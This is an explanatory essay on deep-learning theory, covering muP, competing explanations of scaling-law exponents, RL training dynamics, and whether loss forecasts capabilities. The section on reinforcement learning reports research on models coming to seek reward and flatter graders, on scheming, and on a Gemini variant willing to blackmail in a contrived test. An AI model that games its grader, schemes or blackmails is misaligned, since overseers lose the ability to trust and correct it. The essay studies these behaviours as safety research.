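| Typical starting sum | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the sum if each weight moves by 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Movement per weight that changes the sum by 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

An update that slightly changes the narrow network makes the wide network's sum ten times its original size. Dividing the learning rate by the width throughout the network would fix this layer but make other layers learn too slowly. The embedding layer, for example, looks up a single row of numbers for each token, so its updates don't add up as the network widens.

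Maximal update parametrization, or µP, gives each type of layer its own rule. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the approach in 2021. They wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × n^c

where η₀ is a base value that the developer tunes and n is the width. The exponent c depends on the type of layer and the optimiser. With Adam it is −1 for the layers in the middle of the network and 0 for the embeddings. The last layer also needs smaller starting weights, which shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Yang and Hu chose the exponents so that every layer's features keep changing by a useful amount, however wide the network becomes. They also showed that any choice that neither blows up nor stalls gives lazy or rich training in the limit. µP gives the rich kind.

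In 2022, Yang and colleagues tested the method on Transformers of different widths. Under the usual set-up, the best learning rate fell as the network widened, but under µP it stayed almost constant. They then tuned the settings of a model with 40 million parameters and copied them to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model.

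A model this small needs about 1/170 of the large one's compute to train on the same text, so the tuning budget would cover about a dozen full-length trials of the small model, or many more short ones. A dozen full-length trials of the large model would have taken twelve times its pretraining compute. In practice, any lab would instead tune several small models, fit a trend and extrapolate, so µP saves less than this comparison suggests. But extrapolation is much easier when the best setting stays the same as the model grows.

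The theory does not fully explain why µP works so well. It describes infinitely wide networks, while real networks have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets, and it does not predict how wide a network must be before the best hyperparameters stop changing. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width increases, and that these largely determine the best hyperparameters. Theorists have two competing rules for scaling depth and do not yet know which matters more.

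Theory gives rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. For basic gradient descent on batches of data, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of updates leaves training almost unchanged. For optimisers like Adam, the rule is to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Kaplan and colleagues got the wrong scaling-law exponent in 2020 partly because their batch size and warmup suited large models better than small ones. Better theories of such settings could prevent similar errors, even without explaining the scaling law itself.

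### Three explanations of the power law

It is harder to explain why reducible loss falls as a power of model size and data. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture. There are at least three competing explanations.

One starts from the dimension of the data. A photograph may contain a million pixels, but far fewer numbers are enough to describe how realistic photographs differ. Suppose the data lie on a surface with d such dimensions and a network with N parameters divides it into about N patches. Each patch then has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat function to each patch, its error there is proportional to the width squared. Loss grows roughly as the square of small errors, so

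reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed this formula and confirmed it on artificial tasks whose dimension they could control. The formula is hard to test on language. The 2020 scaling law had an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which would put the dimension of language at about 53, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would put it between 11 and 12. Theorists need to know which exponent is correct before they can check the predicted dimension.

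Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network instead learns separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α is positive. A network with room for only the n most common skills still makes errors on the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, α is also the exponent for model size.

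This explanation also predicts the exponent for data. To see the nth skill often enough to learn it, a network needs text in proportion to n^(1+α), so the exponent should be α/(1+α). That is 0.26 if α is 0.348, the refitted exponent for model size. The refitted exponent for data is 0.366, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the simplest version of the theory fails this test. A version in which a network needs different amounts of capacity for different skills might do better.

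Both explanations trace the power law to a pattern in the data. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues took this approach more directly in 2026, using measured statistics of natural language to predict an exponent for data between 0.14 and 0.19. According to Liu and Gore's *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), this range matches the early part of language-model training, but the loss later falls more steeply.

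Liu and Gore favour an explanation in which the exponents hardly depend on the data at all. A layer with m values has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but a language model has to represent many more concepts than that. It therefore lets concepts share directions, which researchers call superposition, and each concept interferes a little with the others. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Depth helps for another reason. If many layers make similar corrections with partly independent errors, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error in proportion to 1/ℓ. The remaining part of the loss comes from limited training. As a model becomes more confident about the next token, its error signal fades, and Liu and Gore calculate that this part falls as the cube root of training time. They equate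 time with the amount of data, since each update in pretraining normally uses new text. Together these effects give

L = L₀ + c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3)

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, D is the number of training tokens, and the three c's are fitted constants. The number of parameters is about 12m²ℓ, so if width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of m and the size terms fall as N^(−1/3). Splitting compute evenly between size and data then gives an exponent of one-sixth for compute.

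| Exponent | Liu and Gore's prediction | Refitted Chinchilla value |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Data | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| Compute | 0.167 | 0.178 |

Both measured exponents are within two standard errors of one-third. The compute exponent follows from the other two, so it is not a separate successful prediction. On this theory, halving the reducible loss should take 64 times the compute, compared with 49 times in the refitted formula. Simon and colleagues, however, think the measured exponents do not look like simple fractions.

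### How much a good fit proves

The agreement is impressive but not conclusive. Most of Liu and Gore's published fits fix the exponents in advance and adjust only the constants, so they show that the data are compatible with one-third but don't rule out other values. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four models from the Pythia family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. They left out runs with too little training, as their theory allows, and they acknowledge that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is weaker.

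An older experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Liu and Gore estimate from the Chinchilla models that the best width is about 64 times the depth, and that moderate departures from this ratio raise the loss only slightly. They suggest that Kaplan and colleagues found shape unimportant because they tested models near this optimum. But one of the models in that study had 6 layers, each 4,288 values wide, a ratio of about 715. According to the formula, the part of its loss due to limited size should have been almost twice that of the 48-layer model of similar size, making its total loss roughly a tenth higher. The observed difference was under 3%. Six layers may be too few for the formula, which is meant for deep networks, or the best ratio may have been different for that data.

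An exponent can also depend on the formula used to fit it. Adding a constant for irreducible loss changed the exponent for compute from 0.050 to 0.178, so a theory that explained the first figure would have partly explained an effect of the formula. A better test would vary the data deliberately. If the pattern in the data sets the exponent, changing the pattern should change the exponent, whereas on Liu and Gore's theory only the constants should change.

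*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small version of this test. Gore is also an author, so the test comes from supporters of the theory. The researchers gave simplified Transformers a list of labelled inputs and asked for the label of a new one. In the harder version, the correct answer was the average label of the two most similar inputs. The researchers varied how much of the data's variation lay in a few strong patterns. They also compared the usual nonlinear attention, which can focus on the relevant inputs, with linear attention, which is easier to analyse but cannot fully ignore irrelevant ones.

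On the easier version, where the network only had to copy the label of the matching input, linear attention gave a power law in depth whose exponent depended on the data. Nonlinear attention solved the task in a single layer. On the harder version, linear attention stopped improving after a layer or two, while the loss with nonlinear attention kept falling roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ on every dataset they tried. A short calculation explains this. If A is the average squared error of one layer's prediction and C is the part of the error that layers share, then averaging ℓ predictions gives

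loss = C + (A − C)/ℓ

With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the loss is 1 for one layer, 0.28 for ten and 0.208 for a hundred. Adding layers averages out the differences between their errors but not the error they share.

These networks lack most of what a real Transformer contains, so the experiment does not settle where real exponents come from. But it does show how a solvable model can mislead. A theorist who made attention linear to keep the mathematics manageable would have concluded that the data determine the exponent, which would have been true only of the simplified model.

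### Doubts about the whole project

The same worry applies more widely. A linear network cannot learn a nonlinear function of its input. A lazy network does not learn new features, and theories based on it often overestimate how much data a real network needs. Proofs leave the gap that Lavie and colleagues described, and nobody has a rigorous account of a full-size Transformer learning from natural text.

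Simon and colleagues accept that such an account would take a long time, but argue that partial theories can be useful well before then, and µP supports this claim. Some critics point out that researchers have looked for a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the most interesting systems are recent, experiments on them are quick, and physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the search. Others object that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think it needs both, and they list the structure of natural data among their open problems.

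They also consider whether people should bother, if AI will soon understand itself. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI working alone. This is a guess about future systems, and their own argument partly undercuts it, because experiments that need little compute and give quick, measurable results are well suited to AI agents. Their stronger reply is that even if AI systems produce the theory, people who want to oversee those systems will need a version they can follow.

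The evidence so far supports a more modest claim than the paper's title. Theory already helps developers choose some training settings, and a credible explanation of the scaling exponents may be close. A theory covering all of a frontier model's training, including RL, is much further off.

### What reinforcement learning selects

Most of this work concerns pretraining, but the o3 experiment suggests that safety may depend more on RL. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any tendency a model can show, such as checking its work, flattering the user or trying to please the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The team verified it on different models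 and RL pipelines. They want to replace verbal arguments about which traits training favours with quantities that both sides can measure.

The simplest such pressure resembles natural selection. Suppose a model shows a trait in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of attempts with the trait and 50% of attempts without it. If each round of training makes behaviours more common in proportion to their success, the odds of the trait rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. The trait appears in 41% of attempts after 10 rounds and 81% after 20. It spreads as long as it is correlated with success, even if it doesn't cause it.

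Van der Weij and colleagues predict that with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. For example, each round of training might multiply the odds of a local trick by 1.3 on the one task where it works, and the odds of a general strategy by 1.2 on every task. After 40 rounds on a single task, the trick's odds have grown about 36,000-fold and the general strategy's about 1,500-fold. If the same 40 rounds are split evenly across 20 tasks, each task's trick is reinforced in only two rounds and its odds grow 1.7-fold, while the general strategy's odds still grow about 1,500-fold.

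*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model on the forum LessWrong, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks were varied enough. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the variety needed was nearly a straight line against how rare reward-seeking was at the start, so the relationship was approximately a power law.

If this prediction is right, the varied training that would have corrected the coin-collecting agent could strengthen a strategy of pleasing the grader. But useful skills also spread this way. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, works across many environments. Whether varied training makes a model more dangerous therefore also depends on which general strategies the model already has and how much reward each one earns.

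The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In OpenAI's o3, it grew over a long RL run, but that experiment varied the length of training, not the variety of tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, which found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this to refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all RL produces reward-seeking. A direct test of the prediction would give copies of one model the same amount of RL, some on few kinds of task and others on many, then compare how strongly each copy follows the grader.

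Other researchers have looked for regularities in RL without focusing on reward-seeking. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how RL changes a model's weight matrices. They kept only the strongest pattern in each matrix's change, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Describing this pattern for a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns takes 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million, yet these patterns recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. If that holds widely, RL may be considerably simpler to describe than pretraining.

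*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses singular learning theory, which relates a network's learning to the geometry of its loss. The theory predicts that an agent will first find simple strategies that do badly, then jump suddenly to complicated ones that do well. Agents in a small grid world did this, and each sharp improvement in performance came with a jump in a measure of the strategy's complexity. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how the starting model affects the outcome of RL, including through rich-get-richer dynamics. These are early results, and neither a grid world nor a toy model shows how an agent with a frontier model's knowledge will develop.

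### What theory and interpretability could tell an assessor

Suppose a lab plans to double the amount of RL for its next model and asks a safety assessor whether this is wise. A good theory of RL could help the assessor answer before there is a model for interpretability researchers to inspect. The assessor could measure the pressures in the current training run and calculate whether a bad trait is likely to spread. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that the group moved its main effort, for a similar reason, from testing models for scheming (covertly pursuing their own aims) to studying how scheming might arise in future systems. Apollo concluded that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

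A theory of average behavior might correctly predict that a model will break its promises in 9% of attempts, but it would not show whether the model kept them in the rest out of honesty or to please the grader. To find out, once the model exists, an assessor could run an experiment like the o3 one or use interpretability to look for the internal features that led to each decision.

Simon and colleagues think interpretability and the mathematical theory of deep learning need each other. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values, that only a few concepts are active at once, and that a behaviour can be traced to particular parts of the network. A mathematical theory could show when these assumptions hold. For example, if the superposition theory is right, it might let researchers estimate how much other concepts interfere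 with their reading of any one concept. In return, interpretability gives theorists well-defined things to explain, such as the circuits that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a passage.

A result from Google DeepMind shows how much a theory of training still has to explain. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of the company's Gemini model that had learned from example answers written by another model, its teacher. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Deleting the examples that showed a trait was often a poor way to remove it. For both of these traits, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the behaviour but deleting the prompts did not. They traced the cause largely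 to the original teacher but could not identify which examples, or which characteristics of them, passed the traits on. An assessor who knows only that a developer deleted every bad example therefore has little reason to assume that the bad behaviour is gone.

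## Whether predictable loss means predictable capabilities

An assessor would also like to know what a model will be able to do before the lab trains it. Labs can forecast loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and the argument for scaling depends on lower loss bringing greater ability. But nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 nats whether a model will write a working compiler or break into a company's servers. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how well anyone can predict capabilities from loss, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures testing such predictions on their own models.

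### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected cases in which models seemed to acquire an ability all at once. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. Smaller versions of GPT-3, spanning several orders of magnitude of training compute, scored close to zero on problems such as adding three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did far better. Neither the largest GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Google's PaLM did, after about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

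Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets credit for a 20-token answer only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
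|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply, so it doesn't show the earlier improvement.

Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in the BIG-bench collection appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, which give no credit for a near miss. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the gains became smooth. The team also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Small tests also make gains look more sudden, because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

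Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On several tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in models that still scored at chance. Both sides therefore agree that a smooth improvement often underlies a jump in scores, but they disagree about which matters more.

### When a near miss is a failure

An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for predicting when a model will be able to do a task. A program with one wrong token in 20 may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Forecasters can use the smooth fall in a model's errors only if they also know how few errors the task allows. A model needs a per-token accuracy of 96.6% to get half of its 20-token answers right, and 99.65% to get half of its 200-token answers right.

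Small errors in the forecast also grow with the length of the answer. Suppose a lab predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97. The success rate could then range from 23% to 54% on 20-token answers, and from 0.07% to 4.8% on 100-token answers, a factor of almost 70. The lab could therefore predict per-token accuracy very well and still have almost no useful forecast of how often the model will get long answers right.

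Real tokens aren't independent either. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, extends the arithmetic to long tasks. The speaker splits a task into n steps, each necessary for success, and replaces the single p with the probability of doing a step well enough given that the earlier ones went well:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Whether errors are independent makes a large difference. Suppose a model understands a 20-step task in half of its attempts, and gets 99% of steps right when it understands the task and 70% when it does not. Its average accuracy per step is 84.5%, which would give a 3% success rate if errors were independent. The true rate is 41%, because the correct steps are concentrated in the same attempts. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster, which cannot be determined from the average loss. The speaker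 also does not define a step in terms of tokens.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. With the data, tokenizer and architecture held fixed, models of different sizes performed about equally well once they had reached the same loss, which is good evidence that ability tracks loss. But on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scores gave credit for partial progress.

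A loss threshold of this kind is useful after some model has crossed it, because a lab can then estimate how much compute another model will need to reach it. Before that, the lab can't locate the threshold from the scores of models whose loss is still above it.

### Forecasting test scores

Much of the evidence about capabilities comes from multiple-choice tests, whose scores are unusually hard to forecast. In 2024 Schaeffer and another group of colleagues examined five model families on twelve such tests to find out why. To score a question, the evaluator takes the log-probability that the model gave the correct answer, converts it into a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the other listed options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest. The researchers found that each step weakened the relationship with compute.

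Most of the damage comes from the wrong options. Consider one question and two models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 5% | 25% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because it has also learned to give a plausible wrong answer even more. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how probability spreads over the wrong options, which the usual scaling curve doesn't cover.

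In a study from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results for 46 tasks to see how often forecasts from loss work in practice. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it was noisy, stayed flat, changed suddenly or got worse as models improved. Apparently harmless choices, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss, could change the trend.

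Apple's researchers were more optimistic in December 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted test scores to training compute. Earlier forecasters had usually predicted loss from compute and then scores from loss, so errors in the first stage carried over into the second. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, the Apple team found, a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests:

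−ln(accuracy) = A/C^k

C is training compute, and A and k are constants fitted for each test. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side for some test. A model that starts at 25% would then reach 50%, 71% and 84% after three successive tenfold increases. The direct fit extrapolated better than the two-stage method.

The logarithm helps because the logarithm of p^20, the chance of getting a 20-token answer right, is 20 times the logarithm of the per-token accuracy p. This undoes the multiplication that made the gains look sudden. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, the negative natural logarithm of p^20 falls gradually, from 4.5 to 2.1 to 1.0. OpenAI relied on the same property when it forecast GPT-4's coding performance from the logarithm of pass rates. But the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a model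 would produce one correct 20-token answer in about a million attempts, so most labs would record a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm.

The optimistic study by Krajewski and colleagues and the pessimistic one by Lourie's group can both be right because they held different things fixed. Krajewski and colleagues used one way of training and well-known tests on which small models already make some progress. Lourie's group used every task in a collection, including tasks on which small models barely beat guessing. An average over thousands of questions can also be smooth even when scores on individual questions are as erratic as Schaeffer's group found.

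Frontier labs work under the less favourable conditions because they change the data, the architecture and the later stages of training from one model to the next, and any of these changes can shift the curve. The Apple team's largest models had 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens, which comes to at most 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/2,800 of a 10^26 FLOP run. The abilities that worry assessors most are often ones that small models lack completely or that nobody has built a test for.

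### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that let outsiders compare loss with ability at the frontier. Pachocki gave the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, adds the abilities that Pachocki associates with those values. The perplexities below are correct only if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

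| Loss | Perplexity | Model | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Forecast | Further abilities, kind unknown |

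Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are much lower than Chinchilla's. They also span a narrow range. The average loss of a model that could hold a conversation was equivalent to picking among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for a model that could solve open problems.

The decline was also uneven. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses by date and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio is between about four and ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. At the new rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about one year instead of almost seven.

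A scaling law predicts a training run's loss from its compute, as long as the lab keeps training in the same way. It doesn't predict when the lab will find a better way to train or buy enough chips for a larger run. At the end of 2025, extrapolating the trend in OpenAI's own loss over time would not have predicted what followed.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Comparing loss with ability requires one number for ability too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model with ability A should score

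1/(1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

on a test with difficulty D, where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. If s(A − D) rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the expected score goes from 50% to 73% to 88%, so equal steps on the index do not bring equal gains on a test.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. In December 2026 it compared the scores with loss. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese report on the company's post, reproduces the comparison for OpenAI's models.

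| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and credits RL with much of the gain. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models compared but scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

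Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long RL that produced the o-series, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. The table therefore does not show that loss is irrelevant. Kaplan accepts this part of the scaling argument, writing that loss can forecast "the strength of a model after its pretraining". But OpenAI gained more on the index from the later training stages between GPT-4o and o3 than from GPT-4.5's better pretraining.

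Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much of the progress loss leaves out. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text written after all of them had been trained. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and then fitted

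ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

where a and b are constants and "years" is the release date. Two models with equally good base models, released a year apart, would thus differ by 6.9 points. The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) was of a kind that loss does not register.

The two inputs account for 90% of the variation in the scores, which is impressive for such a simple formula. But Ivanov fitted it to existing models and did not use it to predict a new one. The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed, including longer RL and training on the answers of stronger models. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, where the balance between pretraining and RL may differ.

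Even an exact forecast of loss would therefore cover about half of what drives these models' ability. The other half would need a separate forecast, and the published scaling laws for RL cover much smaller runs than a frontier lab's.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

One interpretation of the break in OpenAI's curve is that progress really has accelerated. Raschka sees the data as evidence against the pretraining plateau that many people had suspected during the flat years. Mowshowitz thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is speeding up and will keep speeding up. Pachocki expects that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an "avalanche" as early as 2027.

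The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a less dramatic reading and thinks that several delayed upgrades arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it had a new model, code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months probably passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the research it had accumulated and then use idle compute for a few progressively larger runs, which may have overlapped. gw treats this as the default explanation without insisting that it is what happened.

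If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4. That averages about 0.043 a year, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in early 2025. The first part of the decline therefore took OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

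Finally, the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this worry. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov's results count against that objection because they hardly changed when he replaced code with web pages or miscellaneous text, though he could check only open models.

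Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o, and that its figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of 0.96 instead of 0.91. There could then be a real improvement of about 0.05 during the flat stretch that the figures don't show. Spread over three years, this would raise the earlier rate from 0.022 to nearly 0.04 and lower the ratio from seven to four. Because the tokenizer changed in 2024, it could make the years before the break look flatter, but it could not have caused the fall in 2026.

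Anthropic's curve helps choose between these readings. It runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Anthropic measured it on its own code, so its values can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this if much of OpenAI's break came from catching up on delayed work. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain any speed-up at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration is probably real. The two explanations also imply different results for 2027, because a backlog runs out. OpenAI's unreleased model from November has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the backlog had not run out by then.

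### Trend breaks that don't line up

If loss determined ability, a sharp fall in OpenAI's loss should have brought a jump in its models' scores. METR looked for a jump in the ECI and its own METR Capability Index, but found no break in the trend when the loss fell.

The ECI did break its trend earlier, in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. The frontier's rate of improvement roughly doubled around the time reasoning models arrived, and almost all of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR put Anthropic's acceleration since that October at 1.9-fold on the company's own index and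 called its cause uncertain. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later.

| Company | Index starts rising faster | Loss starts falling faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024, about twofold | February 2026, about sevenfold |
| Anthropic | Late 2025, about twofold | During 2026, less clearly |

At OpenAI the two breaks are more than a year apart. The data for each company are sparse, and no single row is strong evidence on its own. But at both companies, someone watching only the loss would have missed the start of the larger ability gains of the reasoning era.

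On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason for the mismatch. As Techkoll describes their note, they think models differ both in how well they predict the next token, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many output tokens in a row. A model that has learned to plan, check and correct itself over thousands of tokens can do much better on a test even though its base model has hardly changed. Neither capability index limits output length, so this skill raises scores on both.

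If each of the two skills adds points to the index, then from 2024 to 2025 OpenAI's models would have gained mostly from using more tokens and hardly at all from better prediction. In 2026 they would have gained much more from better prediction. If the gains from using tokens slowed at about the same time, the total could have kept rising at a steady rate.

The explanation fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 very well. Its weak point is timing, because it requires one source of progress to slow just as the other speeds up. That could be a coincidence, or researchers might have moved from one to the other. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. A fairly simple test would be to allow every model only a short answer, with no room to reason. If the explanation is right, scores should be roughly flat until early 2026 and then rise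 sharply, as the loss fell.

Loss and capability can also improve together, as in Anthropic's newest unreleased model. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a markedly lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from later stages.

### Forecasting the next abilities

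Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The middle of that range is 0.07 below 0.76. OpenAI would take about five months to reduce the loss by that much at its 2026 rate, and a little over three years at its earlier rate.

The size of this step depends on the irreducible loss, or floor, of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. If the floor is 0.60, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the reducible loss, and another 0.07 would remove almost half of what is left. If the floor is 0.30, the first fall removed about a quarter of the reducible loss, and the second would remove about 15% of what is left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits, along with the gap between loss and any test that people can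 act on. 杨 reports that Pachocki thinks tiny reductions close to the floor could bring very large gains in intelligence.

Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale is slightly unfair to outsiders. They had never seen the scale until November 2026, and a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's private code would have meant nothing to them. But OpenAI's staff had the numbers, and Pachocki says they were surprised. They watched on the company's messaging system as a model answered questions that researchers had been thinking about for years. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's pass rates on short Python problems quite accurately, but those problems already existed and small models could solve some of them. It has published no comparable forecast that a model with a loss of 0.76 would solve open problems in mathematics.

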